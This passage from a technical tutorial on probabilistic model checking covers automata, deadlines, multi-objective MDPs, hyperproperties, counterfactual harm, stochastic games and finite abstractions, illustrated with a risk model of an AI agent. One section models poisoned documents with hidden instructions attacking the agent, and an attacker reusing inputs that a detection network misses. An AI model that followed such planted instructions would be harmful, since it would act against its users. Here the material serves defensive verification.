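The translation is harder because the automaton must not guess. For example, `F G ¬checking` means that from some moment on the agent never checks again. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton handles this formula by guessing when that moment has come, but in a product with a random process, the guess would depend on random steps that have not happened yet. A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express the formula. One solution is a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance rule also lists states that the run may visit only finitely often. Another is a limit-deterministic automaton, which makes no more guesses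 after it passes an accepting transition. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses limit-deterministic automata to learn policies for MDPs from samples, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) uses them in proofs about models with infinitely many states.

### How the effort grows

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, established how much time these questions take in the worst case.

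| Question | Growth with the formula | Growth with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain: is the probability 1? | exponential | linear |
| Markov chain: what is the probability? | exponential | polynomial |
| MDP: is the probability 1 under every policy? | doubly exponential | quadratic |

For Markov chains, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use a method without automata. It simplifies the formula step by step, modifying the chain to match, until no temporal operator is left. For MDPs, they translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making that automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially again. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis also prove that any algorithm for the MDP problem takes doubly exponential time on some formulas.

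A doubly exponential function of 5 is already about four billion (2 to the power 2⁵). But Courcoubetis and Yannakakis point out that programs tend to be large and specifications short, so growth with the size of the model matters more in practice. The formula about checks, for example, needed an automaton with only two states. Later work reduces the computation needed in particular cases. *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* identifies restricted forms of LTL that translate into deterministic automata of only exponential size, and *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) presents a method intended to avoid building the full deterministic automaton.

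### Deadlines

`F done` places no limit on how long the agent may take. A deadline such as `F≤3 done` becomes an automaton with a counter that starts at 3 and drops by one with each step. The agent meets the deadline if the automaton reads `done` by the time the counter reaches 0, and misses it otherwise.

The always-working agent meets this deadline with probability 0.717, as found earlier. By the deadline, it has entered U with probability 0.039 and is still in W or C with probability 0.244. Most missed deadlines therefore happen because the agent is slow, which a longer deadline would allow for.

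| Deadline | Probability of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.717 |
| 5 steps | 0.889 |
| 9 steps | 0.949 |
| 10 steps | 0.951 |
| none | 0.954 |

An operator who requires 0.95 can therefore promise a result within ten steps, but not within nine.

For a single deadline, the k rounds of calculation described earlier for step bounds give the same answer and use less memory than building the product. The countdown becomes useful when a deadline is part of a larger formula. For example, `G (checking → F≤4 done)` means that every check is followed by a finish within four steps. Its automaton starts a countdown at a check and ends it at the next finish. If another check happens in between, the countdown continues, because the older check has the earlier deadline. The formula holds with probability 0.938, compared with 0.982 without the deadline.

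Some requirements about time fit this pattern less easily. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of an alarm. "The alarm fires within k steps" is an ordinary temporal property, but a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window requires counting, which the logic in question cannot do. A finite automaton can encode the count, but it needs about a million states to remember which of the last 20 alarms were false. The survey recommends languages with built-in arithmetic for such cases.

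### How long safety must last

The figure of 0.954 applies to one task. If the agent always works and starts a new task whenever it finishes, D leads back to W, and {U} is the only set of states that a run cannot leave. The agent therefore ends in U with probability 1, and the probability of `G ¬unsafe` is 0.

Over an unlimited number of tasks, the probability that this agent never acts unsafely is 0, but it would also be 0 if the risk per task were one in a billion. A probability over a fixed number of tasks is more informative. The agent completes n tasks without an unsafe act with probability 0.954ⁿ, which is 0.79 for five tasks, 0.49 for 15 and 0.09 for 50. On average it completes about 21 tasks before its first unsafe act. To have a 0.95 probability of completing 15 tasks safely, it would need a risk per task of about 0.0034, roughly a thirteenth of its present risk.

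An agent can have a positive probability of staying safe forever if its risk per task falls quickly enough. If the risk started at 0.046 and halved with every task, that probability would be 0.91. But the agent would have to keep improving without limit, and a finite Markov chain cannot represent such an agent.

The wait action does not help an agent that must keep working. `G F done` means that the agent finishes tasks infinitely often. Every working step carries a 2% risk of moving to U, so W, C and D together do not form an end component, and the maximum probability of `G F done` is 0. A policy can complete any fixed number of tasks and then wait, or it can keep working until an unsafe act stops it.

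### Costs and averages

A model can attach a cost to each state, such as money, energy or time. The simplest cost is 1 per step, which makes the total cost the number of steps. If e(s) is the expected number of steps from s until the agent stops, then for the original agent, which stops in D or U:

```
e_W = 1 + 0.28 · e_W + 0.70 · e_C
e_C = 1 + 0.19 · e_W
```

The solution is e_W = 1.7/0.587 ≈ 2.90 steps, with an average of 1.70 visits to W and 1.19 visits to C. If a working step costs 3 cents and a check costs 1 cent, a run costs 6.3 cents on average.

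By the usual convention, the expected cost of reaching a goal is infinite if a run can miss the goal with positive probability. The agent's expected cost of reaching D is therefore infinite, because 4.6% of its runs never get there. The equations above avoid this by also counting U as a stopping point, but then an agent that quickly does something unsafe has a low expected cost. A report should therefore give the probability of success alongside the expected cost. The expected cost also doesn't show how much runs vary. The average is 2.9 steps, but about one run in 15 takes more than five.

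For a system that never stops, the total cost usually grows without limit, so analysts use the long-run average per step instead. Suppose the operator resets the agent after every unsafe act, so that both D and U lead back to W. A round from W back to W then takes 3.90 steps on average. In the long run, the agent finishes a task on 24% of its steps and commits an unsafe act about once every 85 steps. In an MDP, a policy's long-run average depends only on what it does within the end components where it finally stays. Even a thousand bad steps at the start leave the average unchanged, so a long-run average cannot replace a deadline or a limit on early failures.

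### Several requirements at once

An operator may want the agent to complete as many tasks as possible while keeping the risk of an unsafe act at or below 0.02. An agent that always works has a risk of 0.046, while one that always waits has no risk but completes no tasks.

Let y be the expected number of times the agent chooses to work in W. It visits C 0.70y times on average. Its probability of finishing is 0.80 × 0.70y = 0.56y, and its probability of an unsafe act is 0.02y + 0.01 × 0.70y = 0.027y. If the probability of an unsafe act must be at most 0.02, then y is at most 0.741 and the probability of finishing is at most 0.415.

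A policy can reach this limit by taking the task with probability 0.435 and otherwise waiting forever. This requires both randomness and memory. A policy without randomness either never works or works at least once, which gives a risk of at least 0.027. A policy without memory would have to choose at random again at every step in W, so it would eventually start work and incur the full risk of 0.046. The cap holds only on average over tasks. The agent meets it by refusing more than half of them, and each task it accepts is as risky as before. Completing more tasks at the same overall risk would require a safer way of working, which this model does not contain.

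*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a general algorithm for such problems. Given an MDP, several LTL or omega-regular properties and a minimum probability for each, the algorithm decides whether one policy can meet all the minimums, and produces such a policy if so. It forms the product of the MDP with automata for the properties, which turns the properties into goals to reach, and then solves a linear program. As in the calculation for the agent, the unknowns are the expected numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and, for LTL formulas, doubly exponential in their length, as it is for a single formula.

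Their example has two goals and a single choice among three actions. Action a₁ reaches the first goal with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. Action a₂ reaches the second with probability 0.8 and never the first. Action a₃ reaches each with probability 0.5. A policy can also choose among the actions at random, which can achieve any weighted average of these probability pairs. For example, picking a₁ or a₃ with equal probability achieves 0.55 and 0.25. The Pareto curve consists of the pairs for which no policy can raise one probability without lowering the other. Here it is two line segments, from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and from there to (0, 0.8).

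For larger models, the exact curve can have too many corners to list. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with only two goals. They therefore compute an approximate curve that has, for every achievable pair, a point within a factor of 1 + ε of that pair. This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε.

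The same method can be used to reason about a system part by part. Suppose a language model sends requests to a payment tool. One can prove that the model sends well-formed requests with probability at least 0.99, and separately that the tool pays correctly with probability at least 0.98 if its requests come from a source that meets the 0.99 bound. Together, the two proofs show that the combined system pays correctly with probability at least 0.98. To check the claim about the tool, the algorithm searches for a source of requests that meets the 0.99 bound but makes the tool fall below 0.98. The claim holds if no such source exists. This rule covers every behaviour of the first component that meets its bound, which passing a single number from one model to the next does not.

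### How much a run has to spare

A satisfaction probability counts a run in which a vehicle clears an obstacle by a centimetre the same as one in which it clears the obstacle by ten metres. Signal temporal logic, the logic for real-valued signals, can distinguish the two runs because it assigns each run a number called its robustness. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives the usual rules for calculating robustness, where x is the signal and h is a function of its value.

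| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| `h(x) ≥ 0` | the value of h at time t |
| `¬φ` | minus the robustness of φ |
| `φ ∧ ψ` | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| `φ ∨ ψ` | the larger of the two |
| `G[a,b] φ` | the lowest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
| `F[a,b] φ` | the highest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |

For example, a vehicle might be required to stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle for ten seconds and come within 1 metre of its goal in that time. On one run, it comes as close as 2.5 metres to the obstacle and 0.2 metres to the goal. The two parts of the requirement have robustness 0.5 and 0.8, and the whole requirement has the lower value, 0.5.

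A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the run may or may not satisfy the formula. Renganathan gives the example of a signal with the value 5, for which "at least 5" and its negation both have robustness 0, but only the first is true.

For a stochastic system, robustness varies from run to run, so it has a probability distribution. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) is an early study of robustness for such systems. One can summarize the distribution by its mean, the expected robustness, or by the probability that robustness is positive. That probability is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, which *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) uses to control systems under random disturbances.

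Expected robustness and the probability of meeting the requirement can rank two controllers in opposite orders. Suppose controller A keeps 0.1 metres more than the required distance on every run, while controller B keeps 3 metres more on 90% of runs and falls 1 metre short on the other 10%. B has the higher expected robustness, 2.6 metres against 0.1, even though it violates the requirement on one run in ten and A never does. Expected robustness is also hard to calculate because of the minimums and maximums in its definition, and *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives this as one reason to work with probabilities instead.

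However, A's perfect record is fragile. If its distance sensor reads 0.2 metres too high, every run may violate the requirement, which would reduce the probability of success from 1 to 0. The same error leaves B at 0.9. Renganathan shows that this sensitivity depends on the probability that a run's robustness is close to 0. If a disturbance changes the robustness of each run by less than ε, only runs with robustness between −ε and ε can switch between success and failure. The framework does not yet include the until operator, so it does not cover reach-avoid properties in their usual form.

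Robustness also depends on the units of measurement. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies the robustness of a distance requirement by 100 but doesn't change any probability. If a formula combines distance with speed, its robustness is the minimum of a value in metres and a value in metres per second, and which one is smaller depends on the choice of scale.

### Thirty requirements on agentic systems

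In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) list 30 temporal properties that people might require of language-model agents. The properties cover two models. The first describes a host agent, which receives a user's request, divides it into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents and tools. The second follows each sub-task through states such as READY, IN PROGRESS, FAILED and COMPLETED. They label 12 of the properties as liveness, 10 as safety, and the other eight as completeness, fairness, reachability or transition constraints.

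Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, the list divides differently.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 15 | every user request eventually gets a response |
| Safety | 13 | a sub-task starts only when the sub-tasks it depends on are complete |
| Not a property of single runs | 2 | it is possible to reach a state in which the host agent replies |

Half of the list therefore consists of liveness properties, for which proofs are less common. *TLA-Verus* (2026) reports that an existing proof tool for TLA⁺, a specification language used at Amazon Web Services and MongoDB, works well on safety, but temporal proofs at the scale of whole systems remain rare. Allegrini and colleagues have not yet tested their list against running systems, and leave extracting models from code to future work.

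One of the properties requires every new sub-task to end in COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED. A system can satisfy it by cancelling every sub-task immediately, just as the waiting agent satisfies `G ¬unsafe`. Two others can conflict. One requires every sub-task that the host agent is handing over to reach IN PROGRESS eventually, and the other requires cancelled sub-tasks to stay cancelled. If a user can cancel a sub-task during the handover, no system can satisfy both properties on runs where that happens.

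None of the 30 properties contains a probability or a deadline. The requirement that every request gets a response applies to all possible runs, so it fails if the agent could keep asking for clarification forever, even if the probability of that is 0. An operator could add both a probability and a deadline with `P≥1 [G (request → P≥0.99 [F≤20 response])]`. This means that whenever a request arrives, the chance of a response within 20 steps is at least 0.99, however many requests came before it. Applying the 0.99 bound to the whole run, as in `P≥0.99 [G (request → F≤20 response)]`, is too strict for a service that receives requests without end. If each request has some fixed chance of missing its deadline, the service will almost certainly miss one eventually, so the probability of meeting every deadline is 0.

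## Properties that compare runs or involve an opponent

Most of the requirements so far compare a probability with a fixed limit, but a requirement can also compare two probabilities. For example, an operator whose agent serves two groups of users may want it to be about equally safe for both. For the first group, the agent follows the original table. For the second, it moves from W to U with probability 0.03 instead of 0.02 and stays in W with probability 0.27 instead of 0.28. The same equations as before give a risk of 37/597 ≈ 0.062 that the agent ever does something unsafe for the second group, compared with 0.046 for the first.

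If the limit on the risk is 0.07, the agent passes for both groups. If the two risks may differ by at most 0.01, it fails, because they differ by 0.016. No single run can reveal this difference, since every run possible for one group is also possible for the other. The risk over all users may not reveal it either. If the groups are equally large, that risk is 0.054, which is also below 0.07.

### Secrecy and hyperproperties

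Secrecy has the same structure. Suppose two programs each hold a secret bit and print one bit. The first prints the secret, and the second prints the result of a fair coin flip. Every run of the first program is also a possible run of the second, so any property of single runs that holds for every run of the second also holds for every run of the first. Yet only the first program reveals its secret. If both values of the secret are equally likely, each program prints 1 with probability 0.5, so this probability doesn't distinguish them either. To tell them apart, we have to compare their behavior under different secrets. Changing the secret from 0 to 1 raises the first program's probability of printing 1 from 0 to 1, while the second's stays at 0.5.

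Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" for such requirements, according to *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013). A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends on all of its runs taken together. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, note that the earlier decomposition also applies to hyperproperties, since each one is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

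A program can also leak a secret through its running time. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a password checker that compares two strings letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. All its answers are correct, but a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. If the password has eight lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure this time needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion. To rule out the attack, one can require each running time to have the same probability for every password.

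### HyperPCTL

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's logic, HyperPCTL, extends PCTL with variables for starting states. A formula can then refer to several runs at once and do arithmetic with their probabilities:

```
ψ ::= ∀s.ψ | ∃s.ψ | true | a_s | ψ ∧ ψ | ¬ψ | p ~ p
p ::= P(φ) | c | p + p | p − p | p · p
φ ::= X ψ | ψ U ψ | ψ U[k₁,k₂] ψ
```

Here `a_s` means that the run that started in s is now in a state with label a, c is a number, and ~ is one of <, ≤, =, ≥ and >. To express the requirement on the two user groups, we put both versions of the agent into one model, with the starting states W₁ and W₂ labelled `group1` and `group2`:

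`∀s ∀t. (group1_s ∧ group2_t) → P(F unsafe_t) − P(F unsafe_s) ≤ 0.01`

This formula limits only the extra risk for the second group. A second formula with s and t exchanged would limit it for the first group. Neither formula can replace the limit of 0.07, because an operator could remove the difference by making the agent more dangerous for the first group.

A limit on the difference between two risks is weak when both are small. Risks of 0.0001 and 0.009 differ by less than 0.01, although one is 90 times the other. Differential privacy, a standard definition of privacy for databases, limits the ratio instead. It requires that changing one person's data multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, where ε is a chosen number.

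Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour apply this to a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who did the activity says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4. For "no", the probabilities are reversed. The ratio is therefore never more than 3, so the survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A "yes" is still evidence about the participant, but the formula limits its strength.

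### Checking a formula with copies of the model

To check a HyperPCTL formula, the algorithm builds one copy of the model for each variable and runs the copies side by side. A state of the combined model is a tuple with one state from each copy. The copies move independently, so the probability of a joint step is the product of the individual probabilities. The algorithm then evaluates the formula from the inside out, as for PCTL, and handles "for all" and "there is" by trying every state for the quantified variable.

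The combined model of the two user groups has six states, because both versions of the agent can share D and U. Two copies of this model have 36 joint states, and three have 216. For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but the composition grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) presents an alternative based on sampled runs.

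Each probability in the formula about the two groups concerns one run, so it can be calculated on the original model without the composition. The composition is useful when a formula relates the runs step by step. For example, `P(¬(done_s ∨ done_t) U (done_s ∧ done_t))` is the probability that both runs finish at the same moment, which is about 0.355 for one run from each group.

### Comparisons in MDPs

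In an MDP, whether a secret leaks can depend on the policy. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues describe an MDP in which one action makes the public output depend on a secret number and another does not. An attacker who chooses the actions can pick the first and learn something about the number from how often each output appears. The researchers therefore extend HyperPCTL with "for all policies" and "there is a policy", and a secrecy requirement must hold for every policy.

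They prove that checking this extended logic is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every MDP and every formula. An ordinary PCTL bound depends only on the highest or lowest probability, so checking it requires considering only the finitely many policies without memory or randomness. Comparisons can also depend on the probabilities in between, and achieving those may require both memory and randomness, as the cap of 0.02 on the agent's risk did.

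The problem becomes decidable if policies may use neither memory nor randomness, although it is NP-complete even for formulas with a single "there is a policy" quantifier. But a real attacker may use both, so a proof of secrecy under this restriction does not rule out attacks that use either. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves the same undecidability result for a related logic, PHL.

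*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by limiting the formulas instead of the policies. It allows only comparisons between weighted sums of probabilities, each of which can be evaluated on the original MDP. Policies may use memory and randomness, and many of the resulting problems can be solved in polynomial time.

One of Gerlach and colleagues' examples is von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, take the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. This works for any fixed bias, because "heads, tails" is exactly as likely as "tails, heads". But if someone can choose the probability of heads before every toss, anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61, they can favour heads by choosing 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second. The final result is then heads with probability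 0.521 and tails with probability 0.479. Gerlach and colleagues' algorithm gives one outcome a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1, then calculates the highest and lowest expected reward over all policies. The results show that the two outcomes are not always equally likely, but their probabilities never differ by more than 0.1.

Another example concerns fairness between processes in a ring. A process that holds a token passes it to its left or right neighbour with equal probability, and tokens that meet merge into one. With probability 1, a single token eventually remains, which is the usual requirement on this protocol. A faulty version in which the last process never passes its token on also meets that requirement. We can distinguish the two versions by comparing the processes' probabilities of holding a token infinitely often. These are all 1 in the correct version, but in the faulty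 one they are 1 for the last process and 0 for the others.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

"No worse than doing nothing" compares what happens when a system acts with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a programme at the UK research agency ARIA, gives a formula for it. In slightly simplified notation:

```
Pr_ω( ∃v. Harmed(v, World(AIController, ω))
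          ∧ ¬Harmed(v, World(DoNothing, ω)) )  <  10⁻⁴
```

The symbol ω stands for the outcome of every chance event in the world model, and v for a person. The formula means there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm under the AI controller but would not have if it had done nothing. Both worlds use the same ω, so the same storms and equipment failures can occur in both unless the controller's actions affect them.

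Transition probabilities alone do not determine the value of this formula. Suppose a person comes to harm with probability 0.01 when the controller acts and with the same probability when it does nothing. Let ω be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the person come to harm when the controller acts if ω is below 0.01. The two probabilities do not determine which values of ω lead to harm when the controller does nothing.

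| When the person comes to harm if the controller does nothing | Probability of harm only under the controller |
|---|---|
| ω is below 0.01, as under the controller | 0 |
| a separate random number is below 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| ω is above 0.99 | 0.01 |

All three rows are consistent with the same transition probabilities, but the first meets the limit and the other two exceed it by a factor of about 100. HyperPCTL's copies move independently, so they correspond to the second row. With independent copies, even a controller that does nothing would fail, because comparing it with itself would give a 0.0099 probability of causing harm. Dalrymple therefore treats counterfactual queries as an additional part of the specification language.

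The model must therefore also describe how chance produces each outcome. A structural causal model calculates each next state from the present state, the action and a random noise term. To compare two worlds, one keeps the noise the same and changes the action. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use causal models to define harm in *Counterfactual harm*, and argue that any definition based only on what actually happens conflicts with basic intuitions in some scenarios.

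Data can only partly determine such a model. A randomised trial can estimate the risk of harm with the controller and without it, but nobody can observe the same person both ways. The probability that a person would be harmed with the controller but not without it is at least the risk with the controller minus the risk without it, and at most the risk with the controller. The specification therefore holds if the risk with the controller is below 10⁻⁴, and fails if the controller raises the risk by 10⁻⁴ or more. Otherwise, the answer depends on causal assumptions that the trial cannot test.

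The formula's limit applies to harm to anyone, so if a million people face equal and independent risks, each person's risk can be at most about 10⁻¹⁰. Saving people doesn't count in the controller's favor. But the formula also excludes harm that would have happened anyway, even if the controller could easily have prevented it. A controller that does nothing therefore satisfies the formula perfectly, just as the waiting agent satisfies `G ¬unsafe`.

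### Opponents who choose

In a stochastic game, several players with different aims make choices and chance determines the rest. Calinescu and colleagues define the turn-based version, in which each state belongs to one player, who chooses an action there before the next state is drawn at random. An MDP is a game with one player. Each player has a policy, usually called a strategy in this literature, and fixing all the policies turns the game into a Markov chain.

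For example, the agent might read a document at every working step. An attacker may supply a poisoned document, which contains hidden instructions to do something unsafe. The agent can work in a fast mode or in a guarded mode, which handles ordinary documents less well but is less influenced by hidden instructions. The following table shows the probability of moving from W to U.

| Mode | Ordinary document | Poisoned document |
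|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Guarded | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The probability of moving to C is always 0.70, and the agent otherwise stays in W. The risk that it ever does something unsafe then depends on where the documents come from.

| Mode | 1% of documents poisoned at random | Attacker chooses every document |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.047 | 0.160 |
| Guarded | 0.077 | 0.077 |

If poisoned documents arrive at random, the fast mode is safer as long as they make up less than a quarter of all documents. The guarded mode is safer against an attacker who sees the agent's mode and chooses accordingly. The algorithm finds the best policy in this game using the same kind of equations as for an MDP, but takes the minimum over actions in the agent's states and the maximum in the attacker's. The result is 0.077, which the agent achieves by always using the guarded mode.

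As with the user requests discussed earlier, the worst-case figure may be far too pessimistic for ordinary use, while the average of 0.047 holds only for one assumed mix. An attacker who notices that the fast mode is vulnerable has a reason to change that mix. Even the worst case covers only the attacks in the model. If a third kind of document had a probability of 0.30 in both modes, the calculation would not include it.

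### rPATL and PRISM-games

The logic rPATL expresses requirements on stochastic games. It combines PCTL, costs or rewards, and ATL, a logic for what a group of players can achieve whatever the others do. The formula `⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ P≤0.1 [F unsafe]` means that the agent has a policy that keeps the risk at or below 0.1 whatever policy the attacker uses. It is true here because of the guarded mode. With a limit of 0.05 it would be false, even though the fast mode's risk stays below 0.05 when 1% of documents are poisoned at random.

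PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, supports several kinds of stochastic game. Later versions of rPATL also cover games in which players move at the same time, and games in which their aims are not directly opposed. For the latter, analysts look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) extends two-player games to uncertain probabilities, so the 0.10 probability for a poisoned document could be a range.

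*A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) presents a logic that can compare policies in games with an opponent. One of its formulas is true if a player has a policy that is at least as good as all their other policies, whatever fixed policy the opponent uses. The agent has no such policy, because the fast mode is better against ordinary documents and the guarded mode is better against poisoned ones. Checking whether a game satisfies a formula is undecidable in general, but decidable when the policies' memory is bounded.

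### A security example

A Markov chain can be enough if the attacker's best action is already known. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a study that used one, with steps at random moments, to analyse the Kaminsky attack on the domain name system. This system translates internet names into addresses. The attacker asks a name server about a made-up name and floods it with false answers before the real one arrives. A false answer works only if it carries the request's identifier, which is one of 65,536 numbers. If the attempt fails, the attacker can immediately try again with another name.

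The study examined defences that add randomness, and a calculation with illustrative numbers shows why they help. If 100 different false answers arrive in time in each attempt, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.0015, and at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds with probability 0.78. If the server also picks the network port for each request at random from 64,000 ports, a false answer must also match the port. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds then falls to about 0.00002 for 1,000 attempts and is about 0.02 for a million.

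### Neural perception in games

In neuro-symbolic games, players perceive their surroundings through neural networks and choose actions by explicit rules. For example, the agent could use a network to recognise poisoned documents, switching to the guarded mode when the network flags one and otherwise staying in the fast mode. Suppose the network misses 5% of the poisoned documents in a test collection. If every document is poisoned and the attacker picks them at random from that collection, the agent's risk is 0.082. An attacker who finds one document that the network misses can use it at every step, which raises the risk to 0.160, the same as with no network.

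A model of such a game therefore has to include the network itself rather than just its average error rate, because the attacker's options depend on exactly which inputs the network gets wrong. These inputs usually form regions of a continuous space, such as the space of all camera images or all vehicle positions, so the game has infinitely many states.

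## Finite approximations of continuous systems with neural networks

Consider a vehicle that tries to stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Let x be its distance from the centre in metres, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step, the controller removes a fifth of this distance, while wind and uneven ground add a random disturbance w:

x′ = 0.8x + w

The disturbance is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Since x can be any real number, the vehicle has infinitely many states. A common solution is to divide the lane into finitely many cells, treat each cell as one state of a Markov chain or MDP, and prove a bound on the difference between the answer for this smaller model, called an abstraction, and the answer for the vehicle.

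### Working backwards with integrals

For requirements with a deadline, the calculation for finite models carries over if integrals replace the sums. Let A be the safe set, here the positions from −1 to 1, and let Vₖ(x) be the probability that a vehicle at x in step k stays in A until the last step N. Then V_N(x) = 1 for every x in A, and for earlier steps

Vₖ(x) = ∫ Vₖ₊₁(x′) · t(x′ | x) dx′, taken over all x′ in A

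where t(x′ | x) is the probability density of the next position. One step before the end, the chance of leaving the lane is less than one in a million from the centre and about 16% from the edge.

In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues extend this recursion to systems with a controller by choosing the best action at every step. In their example, a controller must keep two rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours, but can heat only one room at a time. A command to switch works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and leads to the wrong setting with probability 0.1. The recursion gives the best policy and the set of starting temperatures from which that policy succeeds with at least a chosen probability. This set shrinks as the chosen probability rises.

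The integrals rarely have a closed-form solution. In *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, Abate, Katoen and colleagues therefore divide A into cells and build a Markov chain with one state per cell. They choose a representative point in each cell, and the probability of moving from one cell to another is the probability that the original system jumps from the first cell's point to anywhere in the second cell. One additional state, which the chain never leaves, represents everything outside A. An ordinary model checker can then analyse the chain.

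### How the error grows

This chain differs from the vehicle because it treats every position in a cell as if it were the representative point. Suppose that no cell is wider than δ, and that moving the vehicle by a distance d changes its probability of staying safe by at most K · d. Using the representative point then adds an error of at most K · δ at each step. The error from later steps carries over, but it cannot grow, because each step only takes a weighted average of it. After N steps, the two probabilities therefore differ by at most

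N · K · δ

For the vehicle, K is the width of the safe set (2 metres) times the fastest rate at which the density t changes with x (about 4.84), or about 9.7. With 100 cells, each 2 centimetres wide, the bound is 0.19 for one step. By the sixth step it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The chain would need about 19,400 cells to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over ten steps.

Halving the disturbance's standard deviation makes the vehicle safer, but the density then changes four times as fast with x, so the bound gives the same guarantee only with four times as many cells.

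A proof about the vehicle must allow for this error. If the chain's probability can be off by 0.01 and the vehicle must stay safe with probability at least 0.95, the chain's probability must be at least 0.96. The tool FAUST² automates the procedure. The user enters a time horizon and the largest acceptable error, and the tool makes the cells small enough to stay within that error (*FAUST²*, 2014). The tool requires a bounded state space.

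Each additional dimension multiplies the number of cells. At 19,400 cells per axis, a system with two continuous variables would need about 375 million cells, and one with three would need about 7 trillion. A vehicle model that tracks only position, direction and speed has four variables, because position takes two.

### Interval MDPs

A more precise method tracks the range of probabilities inside each cell. In the cell from 0.8 to 1.0 metres in the vehicle's lane, the chance of leaving the lane at the next step rises from 0.036 at the inner end to 0.159 at the outer end. The abstraction can record this interval instead of one representative value. Cutting the cell in half gives two narrower intervals, 0.036 to 0.081 and 0.081 to 0.159. In the cell from 0 to 0.2, the chance of leaving is below 0.00002, so the interval is very narrow even though the cell is wide.

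The result is an interval MDP, which gives lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from each state to each next state under each action. For every state and action, the lower limits must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, so that some probability distribution fits between them. The model doesn't specify which distribution applies, so the algorithm finds the highest risk by choosing the worst one that fits at every step, and the lowest risk by choosing the best.

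For the four-state agent, suppose that the probability of moving from W to U lies between 0.01 and 0.04, and that the probability of staying in W adjusts to compensate. The algorithm starts with the lower limits, which here add up to 0.97, and distributes the remaining 0.03. To find the highest risk, it gives as much as possible to the most dangerous next state. To find the lowest risk, it gives as much as possible to the least dangerous next state that is still below its upper limit.

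| Next state from W | Interval | Highest risk | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| W | 0.26 to 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| C | exactly 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With x_C = 0.19 · x_W + 0.01 as before, the equations for W are:

```
highest:  x_W = 0.26 · x_W + 0.70 · x_C + 0.04,  so x_W = 47/607 ≈ 0.077
lowest:   x_W = 0.29 · x_W + 0.70 · x_C + 0.01,  so x_W = 17/577 ≈ 0.029
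```

These values match those for the two fixed tables earlier, but they now also cover an agent whose probability of an unsafe act changes from step to step within the interval. The agent certainly meets a risk limit of 0.08 and certainly fails a limit of 0.02. For a limit of 0.05, the answer is "unknown".

Using smaller cells helps resolve an "unknown" if the interval came from dividing up a continuous space, but if nobody knows the probability precisely, the modeller needs more data instead. For example, *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses data to derive error bounds that hold for all pairs of cells at once with a chosen confidence.

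### How precise the two methods are

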